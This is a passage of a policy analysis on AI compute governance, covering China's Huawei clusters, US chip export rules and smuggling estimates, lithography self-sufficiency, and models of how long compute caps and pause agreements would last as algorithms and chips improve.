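Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Its computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Huawei's hardware therefore needs about 1.6 times as much power for the same computing speed, close to the 7 nm penalty in the first table. It needs about 2.7 times as much power as Nvidia's newer B200 servers, which use about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The true ratios are probably a little lower, because Horinger's total includes equipment outside the servers.

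A building due to open in early 2028 may be even less efficient. Epoch AI projects that it will use Ascend 950 chips and add 37,000 H100-equivalents while drawing another 135 megawatts, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

The extra power makes a site easier to find. With Horinger's hardware, 10 megawatts supports fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents instead of about 10,000. Epoch AI could tell from satellite images when each building at Horinger opened, partly from blurred colours over the spinning fans of its cooling towers. CSIS warns that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use looks normal. That would disguise the power supply, but satellite images could still show the cooling equipment.

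At half its peak speed, Horinger could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. Huawei's software makes that speed hard to reach. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Even at an eighth of its peak speed, though, Horinger could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

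Horinger is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can do, because a teardown of an Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. TSMC had made millions of Ascend dies for companies that turned out to be buying for Huawei.

### American export rules in 2026

American policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the Commerce Department would refuse to license chips like Nvidia's H200 and let officials decide case by case. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. Exporters could send China at most half as many units of a product as they had shipped to customers in the United States.

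McGuire had warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Sales fell far short of three million. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that an American official told Congress in July that very few had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. The Chinese government was also limiting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

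Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of older-generation chips to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

A further rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

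The threshold for "large" is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at half their peak speed for 90 days, these chips could perform 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 and nearly six times the draft treaty's cap. The threshold applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a customer could rent more in total by spreading its work over unconnected sites.

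A threshold of 760 H100s is fairly strict for the rule's purpose, which is to stop Chinese companies from training the most advanced models on American chips. A treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need a much lower threshold.

### How many chips reach China anyway

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of computing power available to Chinese companies. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, came to nearly the same number.

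| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The smuggling estimate combines 140,000 chips in 2024, a figure from the think tank CNAS, with 312,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a simulation that draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times. It is sensitive to new evidence, as the median was 240,000 until prosecutors revealed one alleged scheme involving $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American prosecutors are also investigating a Singapore-based cloud company they suspect of diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

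Even the lowest estimate for smuggling is nineteen times the 10,000 H100s that one hidden site might hold. Nobody knows how many of the smuggled chips work together in large clusters, and Nvidia won't repair them. But the figures show that export controls can greatly reduce a country's total supply of chips without stopping individual projects large enough to be dangerous.

The figure for Chinese companies overstates China's independence, because many Ascend chips contain foreign dies and memory. The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. One reader replied that delay shouldn't matter much for training and that Chinese restrictions on exporting data are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right, since a training run needs fast links between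 its chips but not between the data centre and the developer's office. The owner of rented chips can also cut off access to them.

### How long it takes to copy a lithography machine

Without EUV machines, SMIC will find it hard to go beyond 5 nm. China has working parts of an EUV machine. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a 15-watt EUV light source that it says is made of 90% Chinese components. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that mass production was three to five years away. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts to be fast enough for volume production. The same month, a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

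Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within the next decade. They suspect that Chinese announcements of progress are partly meant to attract funding and persuade the United States to drop its restrictions. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled an earlier Chinese claim about a simpler lithography machine and said he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

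China is closer to replacing DUV machines. It began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). These print through a film of water, which sharpens the pattern, and SMIC needs this kind of machine for multi-patterning. But the leading Chinese model uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, citing the *Financial Times*).

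EUV lithography took more than thirty years to get from the first experiments in the 1980s to volume chip production in 2019. Air absorbs EUV light, so the process has to run in a vacuum, and less than 1% of the light's energy reaches the wafer. The first machines cost over $100 million, and even Intel doubted they would pay for themselves. Once a machine works, engineers still need years to raise the yield by processing wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting hundreds of steps. Epoch AI assumes about five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip that uses it, so engineers wait a long time for each result.

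Much of this knowledge is never written down, and it spreads mainly when people move between companies. Liang Mong Song was a senior research director at TSMC and worked at Samsung before he joined SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017. Equipment makers also spread it, because their machines incorporate years of development. China can still buy most of the tools for stacking chips. Its share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one such machine, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% by the end of the year.

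Government money keeps factories running while their yields are too low to make a profit. A new chipmaking tool also needs a customer willing to use it before it works well, and Huawei now fills that role. It invests in Chinese equipment makers, tests their machines on its own production lines and presses SMIC to adopt them. An analyst quoted by Stanciuc compared this to managing a project with thousands of suppliers and customers.

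China could probably develop EUV machines faster than ASML did, because its engineers already know that EUV works and roughly how. Chinese researchers are copying ASML's method of making EUV light, in which lasers strike droplets of tin, but they are also trying to make it with electron beams, which might prove quicker to develop. AI systems that can do engineering research could shorten the design work, but they would help less with the months of waiting for wafers or with a supplier who can't yet polish a good enough mirror.

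### Do the controls work, or do they speed up self-sufficiency?

McGuire thinks the controls are working and should stay. He forecasts that Huawei's output will fall every year relative to Nvidia's, and that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman also expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

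The opposing argument is that restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips they would otherwise reject. Jensen Huang made a version of it for years as head of Nvidia, though his company had billions of dollars in sales at stake. In Epoch AI's account, developers who can't get Nvidia chips could run their models on Huawei's and report the faults. Huawei would fix them, and its next chips would attract more developers. This has barely begun, and Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia when they have the choice.

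Beijing's behaviour in 2026 supports the second argument to some extent. It turned away most of the H200 chips that Washington offered, although McGuire had thought it refused Nvidia's weaker H20 mainly to bargain for better chips. Georgetown University's Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing wanted to protect demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Selling more Nvidia chips might therefore do little to slow China's own industry. China's ambition to develop that industry is also older than the controls, since a government plan named AI hardware as a weak point in 2017.

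Both arguments can be right because they apply to different periods. Controls reduce China's supply of computing power now and probably increase its own production in the 2030s. Nobody has measured the second effect, because nobody can observe how fast China's industry would have grown without the controls.

For a compute cap, how Huawei compares with Nvidia matters less than how much computing a dangerous training run needs. CSIS argues that China doesn't need to match the American total if it can put enough chips in one place. It expects this strategy to fail eventually, because training a single leading model may take millions of chips by 2030. McGuire relies on the same trend, in which the compute for the largest runs grows 4.2× a year. But a cap would stop that growth, and better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed to match any existing model, so the controls would hold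 China back less each year even if Huawei never caught up with Nvidia.

### A rival state and a small group

A state in China's position can already make enough chips for a covert project. Huawei's 2026 output equals 880,000 H100s, so a covert project using 10,000 H100 equivalents would take little more than 1% of it. Export controls can't prevent such a project, because the chips never cross a border. Inspectors would have to count chips inside Chinese factories, which requires China's consent. The draft treaty assumes that consent by making China one of its two leading members.

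If China left a treaty or never joined, its weaker industry would still give the treaty's members an advantage. China would take longer to build a cluster, pay more for electricity and have more trouble with software. These handicaps might delay a very large training run by years, but they would matter much less for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which could fit in a small part of Horinger.

Very few other states could do the same. A state would need either a chip industry like China's, which took decades and enormous subsidies to build, or a country willing to sell it chips.

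No current trend would let a small group make its own chips. Even a factory using an older process costs billions of dollars and needs specialised machines, pure chemicals and experienced engineers, and newer processes need more of all of these. A criminal organisation or a company operating illegally would have to buy, steal, smuggle or rent its chips, or use gaming cards. Control over a few large manufacturers therefore remains useful against such groups long after it stops constraining a major power.

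New factories could still help them indirectly by adding sellers. About 21 Ascend 910Cs match 16 H100s, and a chip from a country outside the treaty might not appear in any register that inspectors can read. For now, Chinese companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so few are likely to be left for anyone else. That shortage could end if Chinese memory production grows as fast as the most optimistic forecasts for 2030.

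## How many years would a fixed limit last?

A fixed limit lasts until somebody can train the dangerous model with the compute that the limit leaves them. A model that takes C0 FLOP to train today will take C0 / a^t after t years, where a is the yearly efficiency factor. A limit of L FLOP expires when C0 / a^t equals L, which gives

t = log(C0 / L) / log(a)

With base-10 logarithms, the numerator is the number of tenfold cuts needed to bring the requirement down to the limit, and the denominator is the number that research produces each year.

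For illustration, the examples below assume an initial requirement of C0 = 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of the largest training run known in mid-2026. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is a hundred times lower, so it lasts two years if the requirement falls tenfold each year.

| Limit | Compute allowed (FLOP) | 2.23× a year | 3× | 10× | 20× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s for a year | 1.25 × 10^26 | 2.6 years | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
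| Cap of 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 5.7 years | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 8.6 years | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Sixteen H100s for a year | 2 × 10^23 | 10.6 years | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| One RTX 5090 for a year | 5.3 × 10^21 | 15.1 years | 11.1 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The rates range from the slow one Gundlach and colleagues inferred for 2012 to 2023 up to Scher's headline figure. The evidence since 2023 favours about 10× for abilities that some model already has. Two of the proposed agreements would set a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which has no margin under this assumption and would expire at once.

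The hardware rows assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. On their assumptions, the same chips would do two and a half times as much computation, and the limit would expire about five months sooner at 10× a year. The figures also give only the time until a training run could begin, so a project that needs its chips for a full year would have its model a year later.

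Memory also limits what a single gaming card can train. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, enough to train a model with about two billion parameters in the usual way. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes only 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The compute requirement would have to fall to that level before the model fit on the card. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, this would take 6.3 years instead of 5.3. Developers often train small models on far more data than the rule recommends, in which case memory adds little delay. But nobody knows whether a model with two billion parameters could have a dangerous ability at all.

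### How small a site can inspectors find?

The figure of 10,000 H100s comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who asked which parts of enforcement stop working as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They expect inspectors to keep control of declared chips, because each one can be monitored, and of new chips, because only a few companies make them. Chips that are already hidden become much harder to find as sites get smaller.

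A building that houses 10,000 H100s may cover only 2,000 square metres, but its cooling equipment makes it identifiable. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out.

Sites a tenth of that size don't need towers, and inspectors would have many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A cluster of 100 H100s draws roughly 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much.

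The paper acknowledges that the 10-megawatt cut-off rests on a single satellite-image classifier. The four sites the classifier missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, and its sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. If inspectors can find sites down to 3,000 H100s, the limit on hidden sites lasts 1.4 years instead of 0.9 at 10× a year.

The error could also go the other way. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state deliberately tries to hide them, though they think 100,000 would be difficult. A site with 100,000 could do 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for the assumed run today. The cut-off depends on power, so a site at the cut-off can hold more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. Nvidia's B200 servers need about 40% less power than H100 servers for the same computing speed, so a 10-megawatt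 site filled with them would hold about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

### When money is the obstacle

For a group whose main problem is money, cheaper chips bring the date forward. If the chips for the run cost M0 today and the group can spend M, it can afford the run after

t = log(M0 / M) / log(a × h)

years, where h is the yearly growth in price-performance. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 80,000 H100s a year, and at $26,000 each they cost about $2.1 billion. With Epoch AI's estimate of 1.49 for h, a group with $10 million to spend on chips would wait 2.0 years if methods improve 10× a year. Without any fall in chip prices it would wait 2.3 years, so the difference is small. At 2.23× a year, cheaper chips shorten the wait from 6.7 years to 4.4.

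### If the assumed requirement is wrong

Nobody knows the value of C0, and it depends on which model the limit is supposed to prevent. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, and such a model may take much less compute than a superintelligence. If any publicly known model already meets that definition, C0 is at most about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

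The next table shows how long a cap of 10^24 FLOP would last for different values of C0. It uses the central rates for research that continues freely, research under restrictions, and research that AI systems have sped up. The last rate is only an illustration.

| Compute needed today (FLOP) | Free research, 10× a year | Restricted research, 2× | Automated research, 100× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1 year | 3.3 years | 0.5 years |
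| 10^26 | 2 years | 6.6 years | 1 year |
| 10^27 | 3 years | 10 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^28 | 4 years | 13.3 years | 2 years |
| 10^30 | 6 years | 19.9 years | 3 years |

If C0 is wrong by a factor of ten, the cap's duration changes by one year with free research and 3.3 years with restricted research. An error in the rate of progress multiplies the whole duration, so restricting research extends the cap more than almost any plausible increase in C0 would. Slowing progress from 10× to 2× a year extends the cap from three years to ten. With free research, C0 would have to be ten million times higher than assumed for the cap to last ten years.

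The free-research column may understate how long the cap would last for an ability that no model has reached. At 3× a year, the low end of the range for free research, the cap would last 6.3 years if C0 is 10^27.

The same formula gives the starting limit needed to last a given time. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to hold for decades if necessary. For a limit to last 20 years when C0 is 10^27, it has to start at 10^27 / a^20. At 10× a year, that is 10^7 FLOP, which a phone performs in a fraction of a second. At 2× a year, it is about 10^21 FLOP, or roughly two months of computing on one gaming card. A limit near 10^25 FLOP could last 20 years only if efficiency gains fell to about 1.26× a year. Gains would fall to that rate if research effort dropped to a tenth of today's level and progress were proportional to effort.

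### What if the rate changes?

The calculation so far assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely over ten years. If the rate varies, the limit expires once each year's tenfold cuts in required compute add up to log(C0 / L). A cap of 10^24 FLOP expires after three such cuts if C0 is 10^27. Suppose restrictions hold the rate at 2× for five years, and then covert projects begin to use AI systems that raise it to 100×. Half of the total reduction happens in the first five years and the rest in the next nine months, so the cap lasts 5.7 years instead of the ten it would last at a constant 2×.

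One large invention has a similar effect. Another 7.2-fold saving, the size that Scher and colleagues cite for the transformer, would shorten a limit's life by ten months if ordinary progress is 10× a year, but by nearly three years if it is 2×. Slowing research therefore makes a limit last much longer under ordinary progress, but an unexpected invention then takes more time off it.

Progress might instead slow as the easy improvements run out. If it starts at 10× a year and the pace halves every three years on a logarithmic scale, the yearly factor falls to 3.2 after three years and 1.8 after six. A cap of 10^24 FLOP then lasts 5.1 years instead of 3, and the limit of sixteen H100s lasts 8.3 instead of 3.7. A single gaming card would never be enough, because the requirement would never fall by more than about 21,000-fold. The assumption of a constant rate matters least for high limits, because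 they expire before progress slows much.

A capable model must need some minimum amount of compute, and the human brain offers a rough comparison. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which happens to equal the cap in the draft treaty. If nothing could learn more efficiently than a person, training a model with human-level general ability would take five years on sixteen H100s and nearly 190 years on one RTX 5090.

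Forethought thinks the floor is lower than the brain's level, because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution found the brain's learning methods by blind search. Forethought estimates that better data and algorithms could cut the computation needed by another four to ten factors of ten, which would put the floor between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. An RTX 5090 can do 10^20 FLOP, the top of that range, in a week.

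Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* provides a second estimate, starting from an AI trained with 10^28 FLOP that can fully automate AI research. It allows for software efficiency to improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten, so the floor could be as high as 10^22 FLOP, about two years' work for the card. It also estimates a roughly 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating for a time after the initial boost from automation. Both ranges involve a lot of guesswork, but neither gives treaty designers much reason to count on a floor. Diminishing returns could slow progress well before it reached a floor, which would protect the lower limits.

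### Scharre's forecast and what happened next

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), Scharre forecast that the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. He assumed that the compute needed would halve every 8.4 months and that chips' price-performance would double every 2.1 years. Together these give about 740-fold, which he rounded up. He estimated that training a model equal to GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022 and would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. He also expected a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2028 to match one of 10^26 FLOP in 2024, although by his halving time the 2028 run would need about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

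The compute needed to match GPT-4 fell faster than Scharre expected. He put GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2, which roughly equalled GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index in May 2024, uses 21 billion parameters for each token and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10^24 FLOP. This was a 21-fold reduction within two years of GPT-4's training, while Scharre's halving time implies a reduction of at most sevenfold. At $3 an hour for each H100, DeepSeek-V2's training run would cost about $2 million, half of his forecast for 2024.

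The 2026 figure is harder to check, because developers have little reason to train a model that only equals GPT-4. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, probably took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, twice what Scharre's method gives for a GPT-4 equivalent that year. But it scored 18 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier, so a model that only matched GPT-4 would surely have needed much less compute. If efficiency improves 10× a year and price-performance 1.49×, a 1,000-fold fall in cost takes about two and a half years instead of five.

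Scharre overestimated the growth of the largest training runs. His projection rises from 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 to 2.6 × 10^27 in 2027, which implies more than 10^27 by the middle of 2026. The largest known run by then was about half that size. Thresholds at 10^26 FLOP have therefore covered fewer models than he would have expected, while developers have needed less compute to reach a given ability.

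He also estimated that by 2027, a country that could buy no chips newer than those of 2020 would pay about ten times as much for a frontier training run. Better algorithms would still let it match the leaders' abilities two to three years later. The actual delay has been shorter. Kimi K2.5, from a Chinese company, matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index less than seven months after Grok 4's release. However, his estimate assumed perfectly enforced export controls, and Chinese companies have imported, rented and smuggled newer chips.

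### Months or years?

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. That is much shorter than the two or three years the table gives for a cap when the rate of improvement is 10× a year, partly because slowing AI progress in general is a different aim from keeping one particular danger out of reach. Models below the cap would keep improving and become noticeably better within months. The cap can still prevent a particular danger for longer if that danger needs far more compute than the cap allows. If it needs only three times as much, the cap would last less than six months at the same rate of improvement.

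Scher and colleagues give similar figures for agreements with too few members. If the United States stopped alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach their level in a couple of years.

Governments may also abandon a limit before it fails technically. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower copies much of what the leader discovers, but copying gets slower as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still. However, the follower's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. If it cheated after both countries had paused for a year, it could catch up in 8.6 months. If it cheated after two years, it could catch up in 5.7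 months.

The shorter that time is, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, because inspectors have to discover a secret project before it has overtaken the leader. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In Gan's model, these two conditions meet when the time to catch up is

w = (η / G) × ln(B / G)

where G is a country's gain from mutual restraint compared with a race, B is its gain from cheating without being caught, and η is the cost of monitoring. With G at 1.5, B at 2.2 and η at 27, w is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on the two governments have no level of monitoring that would both deter cheating and be worth its price.

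Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A verified commitment by both countries to do more safety research extends the agreement to 25.5 months. The pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, so under these assumptions it would need considerably cheaper monitoring or other help.

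The payoffs are invented, and Gan says that some of them are not based on any evidence. The model also assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months, which is faster than the recent growth in chip sales, so the real timeline may be longer. But the deterrence it describes is weak. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheating follower would still have a 68% chance of catching up before anyone found out. That level of monitoring may be enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but it would not reassure a government that thinks one successful violation could be catastrophic.

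### What happens when a limit lapses

If a limit ends suddenly, developers can use the chips and methods that accumulated while it was in force. People call this potential for a jump in capability "overhang". Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP ends after five years and the clusters of 2026 are still running. Developers could immediately train with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap. If the world's stock of chips had also grown 2.5× a year, the largest run could use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 50,000 times the cap. That 50,000-fold increase is equivalent to almost five years of efficiency gains at 10× a year.

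Better methods would add less to the jump than better chips, because any method that works under the cap would already have improved the models that developers could legally train. The remaining gains would come from methods that save compute mainly in very large runs and from methods that people had kept secret.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for what would happen after a limit ended. Capability could jump to where it would have been without the limit, or progress could resume at its old pace, leaving the world behind by the length of the limit. The essay predicts something in between. Developers learn from each step, so a 10^28 FLOP training run goes better if they did a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. Five years under a limit would also leave them with less revenue, less investment and fewer experienced staff.

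AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress to see how often such a jump has happened. The closest case it found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963, when drivers first broke the record with jet engines. Engineers had developed these for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very rapidly for two years but never quite reached the old trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also show pauses and sudden growth, but technical difficulties caused those pauses, rather than anything imposed on the field.

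AI Impacts suggests several reasons for this. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In the 1970s, for instance, biologists replaced a temporary halt on recombinant DNA experiments with strict guidelines. Investors and researchers move to other fields and don't all come back. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's main input, so the input improves more slowly.

The last reason is weaker for a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which lets people keep using existing models, because companies would still want faster and cheaper chips to run them. The treaty would have to rely on its ban on developing better AI chips and on how many new chips its members let factories make.

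Some readers of the historical survey weren't persuaded. One suggested as a counterexample the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which restricted battleships while aircraft kept improving. After the limits ended, the United States went from seven large aircraft carriers to more than thirty in about four years of war. Another reader answered that the country would have built many ships in any war with Japan. The survey's author looked for fleet data to settle the question, but some of the available figures were wrong by a factor of ten. A third reader thought deep learning was the best example, since researchers have often broken records soon after new hardware let them run larger experiments.

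Few technologies have gone through a long pause that ended all at once, so we can't tell from history how large the jump would be. But even a large jump wouldn't cancel the benefit of the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines (2026)* models a company that pauses for 12 months to do safety research, in a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody pauses. If the company then resumes at its old pace and gives its extra chips to customers, the chance falls to 15%. If it starts its pause six weeks later and afterwards puts the usual share of its larger computing stock into research, the chance is 20%, so in this model overhang undoes only a little of the pause's benefit. This result depends on safety research being productive during the pause. A company that spent the year waiting would face the same jump without having made any progress on safety.

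The chips that create overhang also make it easier to break an agreement while it is in force. Scher and colleagues concede that a state could switch its inference chips to training and might leave others little time to respond. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a state might need ten years or more to rebuild. The draft still allows the chips because its authors want people to keep using today's AI and think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

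## Can the rules be adjusted fast enough to keep working?

A limit that officials keep revising could outlast a fixed one. They could lower the limit as methods improve, or regulate models based on their capabilities instead of their training compute. Some researchers think the effort is misguided because training compute is too weak an indicator of danger.

### Does erosion defeat compute thresholds?

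Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would probably fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models often outperform much larger ones released a year or two earlier. Developers can also improve a finished model with methods that add little to its total FLOP. A threshold fixed in law would therefore soon miss dangerous models while still covering harmless ones.

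Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had misunderstood what the thresholds are for. They agree that compute is a crude measure of a model's abilities and an even cruder measure of its risks. But they see a threshold as a first filter that selects the models regulators should look at. Tests and risk assessments then determine what precautions the developer must take.

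A compute threshold can serve as a first filter because it is easy to apply early, even if it is inaccurate. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing any code. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler think developers can't easily evade such a rule, since using less compute usually produces a weaker model. They accept that better algorithms weaken a threshold over time, but they expect this to happen gradually.

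Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds as a first filter works for laws that require reports and safety tests. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money, and officials can lift the requirements after a review. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody examines it and the mistake may go unnoticed. The defence doesn't work for a compute cap, which forbids training based on compute alone, with no later review to correct errors. Heim and Koessler say that compute should generally not determine which precautions are ultimately required.

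Gradual change looks less likely than it did in 2024. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, and that such a rule had already failed to cover an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

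The disclosure also matters for treaties. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 90 days on about 13,000 H100s, which is close to the size of the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think could escape detection by satellite. On LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the news really bad for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post also noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Another user noted that McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more compute.

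Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. At the time, later training usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They acknowledged that later training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The EU's AI Act instead suggests counting everything that enhances a model before release. The EU's approach suits current models better, because reinforcement learning has since produced some of the largest gains in ability.

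### Who meets a new danger first

Better efficiency helps small developers and large ones at the same time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The variable i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h gives the FLOP that money buys, which increases as chips get cheaper. The function f_a gives the model's performance p for a given amount of FLOP, which increases as algorithms get better.

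Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance each year. A company that spends a hundred times as much as its competitors also benefits, so it normally stays ahead and discovers new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

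If both developers have equally good methods, the length of the lead is

lead = log(B / b) / log(a)

where B is the large developer's compute, b is the small one's, and a is the yearly efficiency factor. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP today, and the two developers can use 10^26 and 10^24. At 10× a year, the large developer reaches the ability after one year and the small one after three, which gives a lead of two years. At 3× a year the lead is 4.2 years. Large developers can extend it by spending more each year or keeping their best methods secret.

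Actual leads have been much shorter than this. The best closed models have usually been four to seven months ahead of open-weight models, and governments should plan around that period.

A lead of a few months is useful if someone can build a defence in that time. The leading developer can warn the government, and software companies can repair flaws, as AISI suggests. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. In biotechnology, for instance, attackers may have such an advantage that even a much better model can't protect people from a worse one. They recommend that governments prepare to restrict the spread of such abilities early.

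The lead also disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them. It gives no protection against a model that its own developer can't control, because the first such model is already dangerous. Where performance has a ceiling, extra compute hardly helps once the leader gets close to it, and smaller developers catch up.

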